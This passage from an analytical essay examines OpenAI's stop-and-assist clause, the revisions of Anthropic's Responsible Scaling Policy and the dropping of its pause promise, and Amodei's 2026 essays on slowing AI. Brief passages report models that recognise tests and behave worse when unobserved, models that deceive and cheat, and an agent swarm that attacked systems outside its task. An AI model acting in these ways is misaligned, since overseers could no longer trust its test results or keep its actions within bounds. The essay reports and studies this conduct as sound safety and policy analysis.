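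March 2028 was 21 months away when they wrote, within the charter's two years. Their forecast still would not trigger the clause, because it concerns OpenAI's own systems and the clause applies to a rival's. They also wrote "may", which need not mean a better-than-even chance. And a system that does much of the work in AI research could fall short of the charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

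Recent evidence on how far OpenAI's agents can work alone is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run them. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention.

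The rivals' statements raise similar difficulties. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In June 2026 Anthropic reported internal evidence of recursive self-improvement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. That suggests a company may be getting close to AGI, but neither statement gives a probability for AGI as the charter defines it. Still, if OpenAI expects so much from its own systems by 2028, it could not easily maintain that AGI is far off for a rival of similar ability.

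The meaning of AGI has also become less settled. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, used the term for systems "generally smarter than humans". By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which sounds more like a product than an event that would end a race. OpenAI once had a separate reason to decide when AGI had arrived, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would then lapse. According to the programmer Willison (2026), that arrangement appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

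OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether any rival meets the condition, or how it would find out. The forecasts do not prove that the trigger has been met, but they are short enough that the question needs an answer. Two companies could hardly negotiate the transfer of people, computers and secrets in a few weeks, so OpenAI should already be preparing if it intends to keep the promise.

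### From "we commit" to "we expect"

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI still listed the clause among the features of its structure that would align its incentives with a good outcome. Others were a limit on investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Those features would have made it easier to stop competing, since investors had been told in advance that safety might come first. None of the three later posts below mentions the clause.

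| Post | Slowing | Sharing findings or helping others | Government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) | Slowing together "will likely be important"; limits on computing "may be important" | Cites the stop-and-assist clause | It is "important" that governments have insight into large training runs |
| *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) | "We could collectively agree" to limit the growth of capability | No promise | Governments "could" set up a joint project; an inspecting authority is "likely" to be needed |
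| *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) | Research can inform "whether the whole field should slow" | Leading developers "should" share safety research and what they learn about risks | OpenAI "will probably need to work closely" with several governments |
| *Our principles* (April 2026) | "We expect" periods of solving problems with others before proceeding | OpenAI "will work with" others on new risks | "We need to ensure" that key decisions are democratic |

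OpenAI made its firmest statement about its own conduct in the first of these posts. It wrote in 2023 that if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". This covers only deployment, and OpenAI did not say how it would measure the balance. OpenAI also said it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. This ratio is close to the gap that a contingency plan has to track, and OpenAI could have promised to slow down if it fell, but did not.

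Astral Codex Ten's post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil firm that promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future. It argued that even an honest firm might be biased towards waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes. The comparison is a little harsh, because OpenAI also described current precautions, such as releasing models gradually. But it fits the promise to change course "at some point", since nobody could tell when that point had arrived.

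*Governance of superintelligence* contains the most concrete proposal for pacing, a yearly limit on how much the capability of the leading systems may grow. The three authors did not suggest a rate or say whether OpenAI would observe a limit before others did. They thought a new international organisation would have to support an agreement on the limit. They also argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence altogether would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would require something like a global surveillance regime.

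By 2025 OpenAI was treating a slowdown as a decision for the whole field. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, after an incident led OpenAI to pause some training, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

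A company can share its findings long before anyone is close to AGI. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons, and thought this would make sharing its safety research more important. In the earlier invented example, if sharing let every company's safeguards double as fast as capability, they would never fall behind.

Safety and capability are hard to separate. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, so publishing that work could also help rivals build more capable models. A shared warning does not oblige anyone to act. OpenAI's 2025 recommendation is useful because it covers both safety methods and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", but OpenAI did not say which findings it would release if others kept theirs secret.

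OpenAI made its strongest proposals for government control in May 2023, when it imagined an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. OpenAI also suggested that major governments could create a single project for many existing efforts to join. This would be a sort of stop-and-assist for everybody, and OpenAI would not have to judge which rival had good values. In 2025, OpenAI instead wrote about working closely with governments if superintelligence arrived unusually fast, and argued for minimal new regulation of AI at around the current level.

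Between 2018 and 2026, OpenAI's texts came closer to addressing failed alignment, but its promises became weaker. In 2018 it promised to stop competing and help a rival in a situation that might have nothing to do with alignment. In 2026 Altman wrote directly about solving alignment problems, but as something he expected to happen. Some of this change is reasonable, because a company can promise to stop its own work but can only recommend that an industry slow down.

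### Whether the clause still applies

Several journalists treated *Our principles* as a replacement for the charter. Euronews (2026) compared the two texts as versions of the same principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presented the new one as a rewrite. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* said something had "definitely changed". OpenAI's conduct gives this reading some support. Altman did not mention the charter in the new document. That June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and linked to Altman's text. On this reading, OpenAI has dropped the promise and left the old page online.

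The other reading is that the newer document adds to the older one. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, where the company describes it in the present tense as the principles "we use". When OpenAI restructured, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its for-profit company would publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists using those principles as a condition of the state's consent. Not For Private Gain concluded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had recommitted to the clause, but that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

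OpenAI does not appear to have explained the omission. If Altman had meant to withdraw the clause, he would have broken a promise he made in the same document to be open about such changes. This suggests that the clause survives, at least formally.

The clause may have been left out for a reason Altman did not give. It assumes that one good project might win and that helping it would be safest. In *Our principles*, Altman warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and wants as many people as possible to have AI. Someone who believes that could reasonably think that joining forces with the leader would make things worse. If OpenAI has reached that conclusion, it has changed its mind about what to do when a careful rival is ahead, and the public cannot learn this from the charter.

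In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare to carry it out. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

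## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

OpenAI has left its stop-and-assist clause online without saying whether it still applies. Anthropic openly withdrew a promise that dealt more directly with safety falling behind capability. In September 2023, it promised to stop building more capable models whenever it could not meet its own safety standards for them. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with plans for itself, recommendations for the whole industry, and a few commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

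Both texts are versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI, says that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since the first version. A change to the RSP can therefore affect what other companies promise.

### The rule of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by what they could do. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or would have a low-level ability to act on its own.

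Each level required containment measures, such as security against theft, before Anthropic trained a model of that level, and deployment measures before it let anyone use the model. If Anthropic could build a model but could not meet the rules for that model's level, it would pause scaling, delay deployment or both. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so Anthropic could not get round a pause by making a model smarter without making it bigger.

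In *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the threat of a pause would motivate it to solve safety problems, since solving them would unlock the next model. It could also use its best existing models to develop the safeguards for the next level.

Version 1.0 answers three of the five questions fairly well. One trigger for ASL-3 was a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks, which tested whether a model could gather resources and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause, and could resume work once the safeguards met the standard. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. But the policy was voluntary, and nobody outside the company could penalise Anthropic for failing to pause.

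The policy was much less definite about alignment. Anthropic had not yet written the rules for ASL-4 and above, where a model's own behaviour would matter most, so it had not defined the point at which stalled alignment research would require it to pause. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It thought the safeguards might need methods that did not exist yet, such as examining a model's inner workings to show that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic.

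In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out calling a dangerous model acceptable because rivals already had equally dangerous ones. Williams and Freund quote a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", which would not have covered an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards. Anthropic's example was a bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop.

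### Wider exceptions and moving triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open with the same sentence, which calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But version 2.0 widened the escape clause by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

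Suppose a rival was a month from releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and any user could bypass that model's safeguards. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to hold back its own model until its own safeguards were ready, unless a global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, it could have weakened those safeguards to keep up with the rival. So by October 2024 the promise to pause already depended on what competitors did, although many outsiders still read it as unconditional.

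Anthropic also changed some of the triggers. Early signs that a model could survive and copy itself had been enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, but under version 2.0 they led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first chose, did not justify the stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups. In May 2025 it began to apply ASL-3 safeguards and stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risk.

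These explanations are reasonable, but each change made it easier for Anthropic to continue development without pausing, and Anthropic changed its security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard.

The policy still produced safeguards. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits it with the development of classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, even though it could not prove that its models were dangerous enough for ASL-3. A contingency plan should work this way. The cost to the company was reasonable, so applying the safeguards did not severely test its willingness to stop.

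On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required it to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy and dropped the requirement to make that case.

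### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive work inside an AI company will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems' abilities, their behaviour and its monitoring. It expects to meet the recommended standard as well, but does not guarantee that it will.

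Anthropic publishes the descriptions in Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals, and it does not have to stop training if it misses one.

| Version | What Anthropic does if safeguards fall behind | When it may carry on |
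|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pauses scaling, delays deployment, or both | In an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Does not train or deploy the model | Also if a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delays in two situations that depend on rivals | In every other situation |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, but says it would consider pausing in other situations | In every other situation |

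Anthropic made the change in version 3.1 after readers asked for clarification. It explained that it had always been free to pause in any circumstances and was now stating this more clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This resembles the one-sentence plan given earlier as an example of a weak plan. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models that November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

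Later revisions strengthened oversight a little. Since version 3.2, in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Version 3.3, in May, mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic does not appear to have published a version after 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

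### Three commitments that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to pause. Its three commitments have not changed since version 3.0. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for AI that could replace its entire research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Must it delay? | What ends the delay |
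|---|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes | The argument succeeds, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes | Anthropic catches up |
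| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily | Does not apply |

Anthropic promises that when it is in the lead, it will do what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. How much safety this adds depends on the size of the lead. In the invented example from the start, a company that stopped at month 12 needed six months for its safeguards to rise from 4 to the required 8. Suppose Anthropic were that company, had a six-month lead, and no longer considered the lead significant once it fell to two months. It could resume after four months, with safeguards at about 6.3, about a fifth below the required level.

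The commitments also allow Anthropic to continue development in the situation where alignment has most clearly fallen behind capability. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are equally advanced, both are about to build highly capable models, and neither can show that its model is aligned. Anthropic is not in the lead, so it need not delay on that ground. The rival cannot make a strong argument for safety, so Anthropic has no standard to match.

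Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it knows too little about its competitors. It must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about them, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a situation applies. Anthropic would have kept more of the old promise if it had committed to delay unless it had evidence that a rival was racing ahead unsafely.

Anthropic decides which situation it is in. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and the development plans that follow. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. In that case, Anthropic must also publish an assessment of its competitors and an account of what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This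 is a useful check on the escape clause, and close to what METR asked for in 2023, but everyone who approves the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

### Why Anthropic would not stop alone

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said in February that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

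A simple game with invented scores shows when the argument holds. Two equally capable companies each decide whether to pause. The scores combine everything a company cares about, including its own safety and its business.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 each | Company 0, rival 3 |
| Company continues | Company 3, rival 0 | 2 each |

Both companies do best if both pause, but a company that pauses alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. A company that pauses can expect a score of 4*p*, and one that continues can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good as continuing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least two thirds.

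If its rival were equally likely to pause or continue, a company would expect a payoff of 2 from pausing and 2.5 from continuing, so it would continue. If a credible promise from the rival raised the chance of the rival pausing to 90%, the company would expect 3.6 from pausing and 2.9 from continuing, so it would pause. A conditional promise works well here because each company would rather pause with the other than race ahead alone, and neither has a reason to break the promise once both believe it.

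If the score for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, continuing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* from pausing, however likely the rival is to pause. Even a company certain that its rival would pause could gain a point by continuing, so if the two companies exchanged conditional promises, both would have a reason to break them. A fine of more than 1 for continuing alone would make their agreement stable, and a fine of more than 2 for continuing at all would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did.

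Appendix A would not help two companies that are level with each other and both unable to align their models, even in the easier version of the game. If both had adopted it, neither would have to delay, and each would get a payoff of 2 when it could have had 4. Each would instead need to promise to pause if the other does, and they would need some way of checking.

The game also depends on a lone pause being worth nothing. If a lone pause alarmed governments enough to be worth 1, then at the original scores a company should pause even when the chance of its rival joining is only one half. If it were worth 2, pausing would never be the worse choice. Anthropic planned for such an alarm in its 2023 post about what to do if safety proved unsolvable. A full account would also include how continuing affects rivals, since a leader that never slows down gives them a reason to hurry.

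In practice, a company can revisit the choice between stopping and continuing. A company with a lead can slow down without being overtaken, so the argument that careless developers would set the pace does not apply until the lead is nearly gone. After that, one company's restraint mostly changes who is in front. Restraint by many companies or countries avoids this problem, though it has the other drawbacks that Carlsmith warns of.

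He roughly estimates that each year of delay must cut risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year's pause would cut the total risk by 2 points if all the companies joined, but by only 0.05 points if one company paused while its rivals carried on. The joint pause would easily meet his threshold and the lone one would not. A real pause would be messier than the one he assumed, so the required cut is probably larger.

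### Karnofsky's case against promising

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, led the development of version 3.0. He published a longer defence of it in a personal capacity, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). It goes further than the company's, because he thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He says he first pushed for the change in February 2025 and wishes it had come sooner.

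He says such policies were originally meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He did not count a voluntary pause among the core goals. METR's 2023 proposal, which he helped develop, already had an escape clause.

He also argues that the threat of a pause distorts judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of its higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a very damaging pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models fell short of those thresholds, or that its safeguards were good enough. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But a researcher whose result could force the company to pause has a strong incentive to look for a different result, and that incentive would grow as models approached the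 threshold.

Under the policy, those thresholds also seemed to require security against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this security in time except by pausing, potentially for years. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never arrived. Karnofsky thinks people work better towards a target that is difficult but achievable.

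The early results of the new Roadmap give this some support. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned long-shot security projects and finished a report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed a system for finding ways round its weapons safeguards, almost three months early. The system had to match all the outside participants in the company's bug-bounty programme, a research problem Anthropic had been only moderately confident of solving. But Anthropic set these goals itself and judged that it had met them, and launching a project is much easier than making it succeed. The results also don't show what Anthropic would do if it missed an important goal.

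Karnofsky's strongest argument is that there is a large "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic began to apply ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company that paused in the grey zone would be asking its rivals and the government to accept a danger it could not demonstrate. Karnofsky expects that, in the political conditions of early 2026, such a company would have looked deluded and helped its competitors raise money and recruit.

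For this reason he rejects the claim that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the second version of the game, where both would prefer a joint pause but each is tempted to cheat. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would welcome another's pause as an opportunity. A rival that believed the danger was small might score a joint pause at 2 and a joint race at 3. Exchanging promises would not persuade it to stop, so somebody would have to force it to stop or change its mind about the danger.

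If Karnofsky is right about such rivals, Appendix A cannot achieve much, as he accepts. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions, with few benefits and few drawbacks. He also says he does not believe this sort of policy would make any leading AI company unilaterally slow down by a significant amount.

Karnofsky's argument is less convincing as a reason to promise nothing. A company most needs a rule in the grey zone, where the evidence doesn't settle the decision. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He hasn't made it a commitment because he has very low confidence that he could define those circumstances well enough in advance. But Anthropic could have published a provisional list and let the board or the trust depart from it if they explained why. Outsiders would then at least have known what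 kind of situation Anthropic thought would justify stopping. The political conditions have also begun to change, and by November 2026 Amodei was arguing for legislation and restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and earlier versions made clear that it could do so. But many people had understood the pause as a firm promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He had argued at the time that the company could never meet its higher security standards and would have to rewrite them, and says employees dismissed this. He calls the new version a meaningful breaking of a promise.

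This account is one person's memory of private conversations, although he also quotes a public one. Karnofsky concedes the central point, that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The opening sentence of version 2.0 encouraged it by presenting the policy as a public commitment, while the wider exception was in a footnote.

Another critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its earlier promises. That is a better question than whether the wording allowed the change. Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause, or a legislator decided that voluntary policies made a law less urgent. In both cases, Anthropic would have gained from the promise without having to keep it, and neither person could easily undo their decision.

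Another commenter disputes that Karnofsky has been consistent, citing his paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The record is mixed, because that paper contained both a duty to delay and an escape clause. Karnofsky has hardly changed his position on the escape clause, but he has changed his view of how much the rest of the commitment was worth.

Williams and Freund at first thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking such a promise would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would send a credible warning. A Risk Report in which the company admitted to unacceptable danger and justified going ahead would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

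They noticed that Anthropic had reversed the default for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and raises it only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards.

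Their view became more favourable after they studied the change more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought the collective action problem was real. They saw three choices for the company: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the promise became inconvenient, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, mainly because it was honest, and they valued the Roadmap and the reports on internal models. They think whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

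Honesty is a good reason to stop making a promise one does not intend to keep, but it does not determine what should replace that promise. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could also have kept the old rule until it needed the exception. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he feared that staff would have had two incompatible plans, and that nobody would have been alarmed when Anthropic did need the exception. He also warned that this might happen soon.

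### The threshold in November 2026

Within nine months, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which defines a highly capable model (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

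The threshold requires the pace of progress to double. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally would in two. The doubling must plausibly come in large part from AI doing research, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

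Since July, a steady pace of progress has not met Anthropic's threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, AI might keep progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have fallen by half because researchers were running out of easy ideas. AI would then have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as met. It argues that such a trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

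Under the policy that Anthropic withdrew in February, the finding could have led to a pause or slowdown. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 took this threshold from the old policy's highest level for AI research, and Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model past that level would have required one. The wording has changed since then, and Anthropic had not found that any existing model qualified. Anthropic could also have tried to use the escape clause, but it would have had to say that it was doing so and press the US government for regulation.

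Under the current policy, Anthropic has to carry out its own plans, including close monitoring of its internal AI development, systematic tests of alignment and research on security. It must delay only if one of the situations in Appendix A applies. A forecast about future models might mean that Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable one, though the company did not say which models it meant or when they would arrive. A required delay would also depend on clear evidence that no competitor was close, which is hard to imagine given OpenAI's own forecasts for automated research. Anthropic was still evaluating what the finding implied.

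The episode partly supports Karnofsky. No longer facing an automatic pause, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, before any single model had clearly reached it. Karnofsky said the old policy discouraged this kind of early admission. However, Anthropic made the admission in a prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. It is also easier for a company to admit it has met a threshold when doing so has few consequences.

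Outsiders cannot easily check the decision. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

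A difference of 0.03 is far too small to settle such a question, and the public has less evidence than METR had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Those developers would need that evidence to judge whether Anthropic had a highly capable model, and if they adopted commitments like those in Appendix A, they would have to make that judgement before they knew whether to delay.

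## Dario Amodei's 2026 essays on slowing development

Amodei set out his position on slowing AI in four essays in 2026, and in each he wanted governments to do more than in the one before. In January, a month before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, he wrote that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was writing that companies must slow down.

### Why he thought slowing was impossible

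In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei took up the risks he had set aside in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce a deal with them.

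Amodei did see a path to a "slight moderation" in AI development. Democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which would hold the autocracies back for a few years. The democracies could then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully, under laws and standards that covered all their companies. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. It was an addition to Amodei's 2024 position, which was to use such a lead for military superiority and bargaining power.

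Amodei proposed addressing misaligned AI through better training, research into what happens inside models, monitoring with public reports of bad behaviour, and legislation. He acknowledged that testing can prove little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered it to believe that nobody was evaluating it. He also doubted that many AI systems could keep one another in check, an idea Zuckerberg would propose that August, because companies use similar training methods and their systems might fail together.

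Amodei thought Anthropic could realistically train Claude, by the end of 2026, to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values the company uses in training. He did not say what Anthropic would do if it missed that goal. He asked governments only for laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. He thought rules written too early might backfire and would burden people who doubt the danger and could be right. He would support much stronger action given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

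### From disclosure to the power to block

By June, Amodei had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He now wanted governments to treat advanced models like aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground.

Amodei's proposal would require outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei limited this power to those four areas and wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

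This comes close to a contingency plan that the government would carry out. Its weakness is that it applies to deployment, while automated research happens inside the company, often before any customer sees the model. A rule about releases could therefore come too late for the danger that worried Amodei most by the autumn. He expected that AI might soon be less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. That would call for harsher measures, but he thought it was too early to design them.

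### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development. A report on 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), gave a slightly lower count. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Barak, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had coined the term "pacing".

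The letter asks for a way to slow down but does not say that anyone should use it yet. It explains that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Amodei's September essay was partly a response to that. He took his title from a phrase in the letter and offered one voluntary step.

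### What changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing capability growth. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no worse aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every leading company to act as if its own agents had caused the incident.

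The essay appeared on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

Amodei was already worried about self-improvement in January, when he wrote that AI was substantially accelerating Anthropic's work and might build its own successors within one or two years. The incident gave him evidence he had lacked then, a concrete case of misaligned agents doing harm outside a laboratory. He then asked for stronger measures, as he had said he would if stronger evidence arrived.

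He had also changed his mind about what a slowdown could achieve. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he thought even one or two extra years of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

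The incident did not weaken Amodei's January argument about authoritarian countries. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports his view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If that is right, the democracies could slow down by two years without falling behind only if export controls first widened the gap or China slowed down too.

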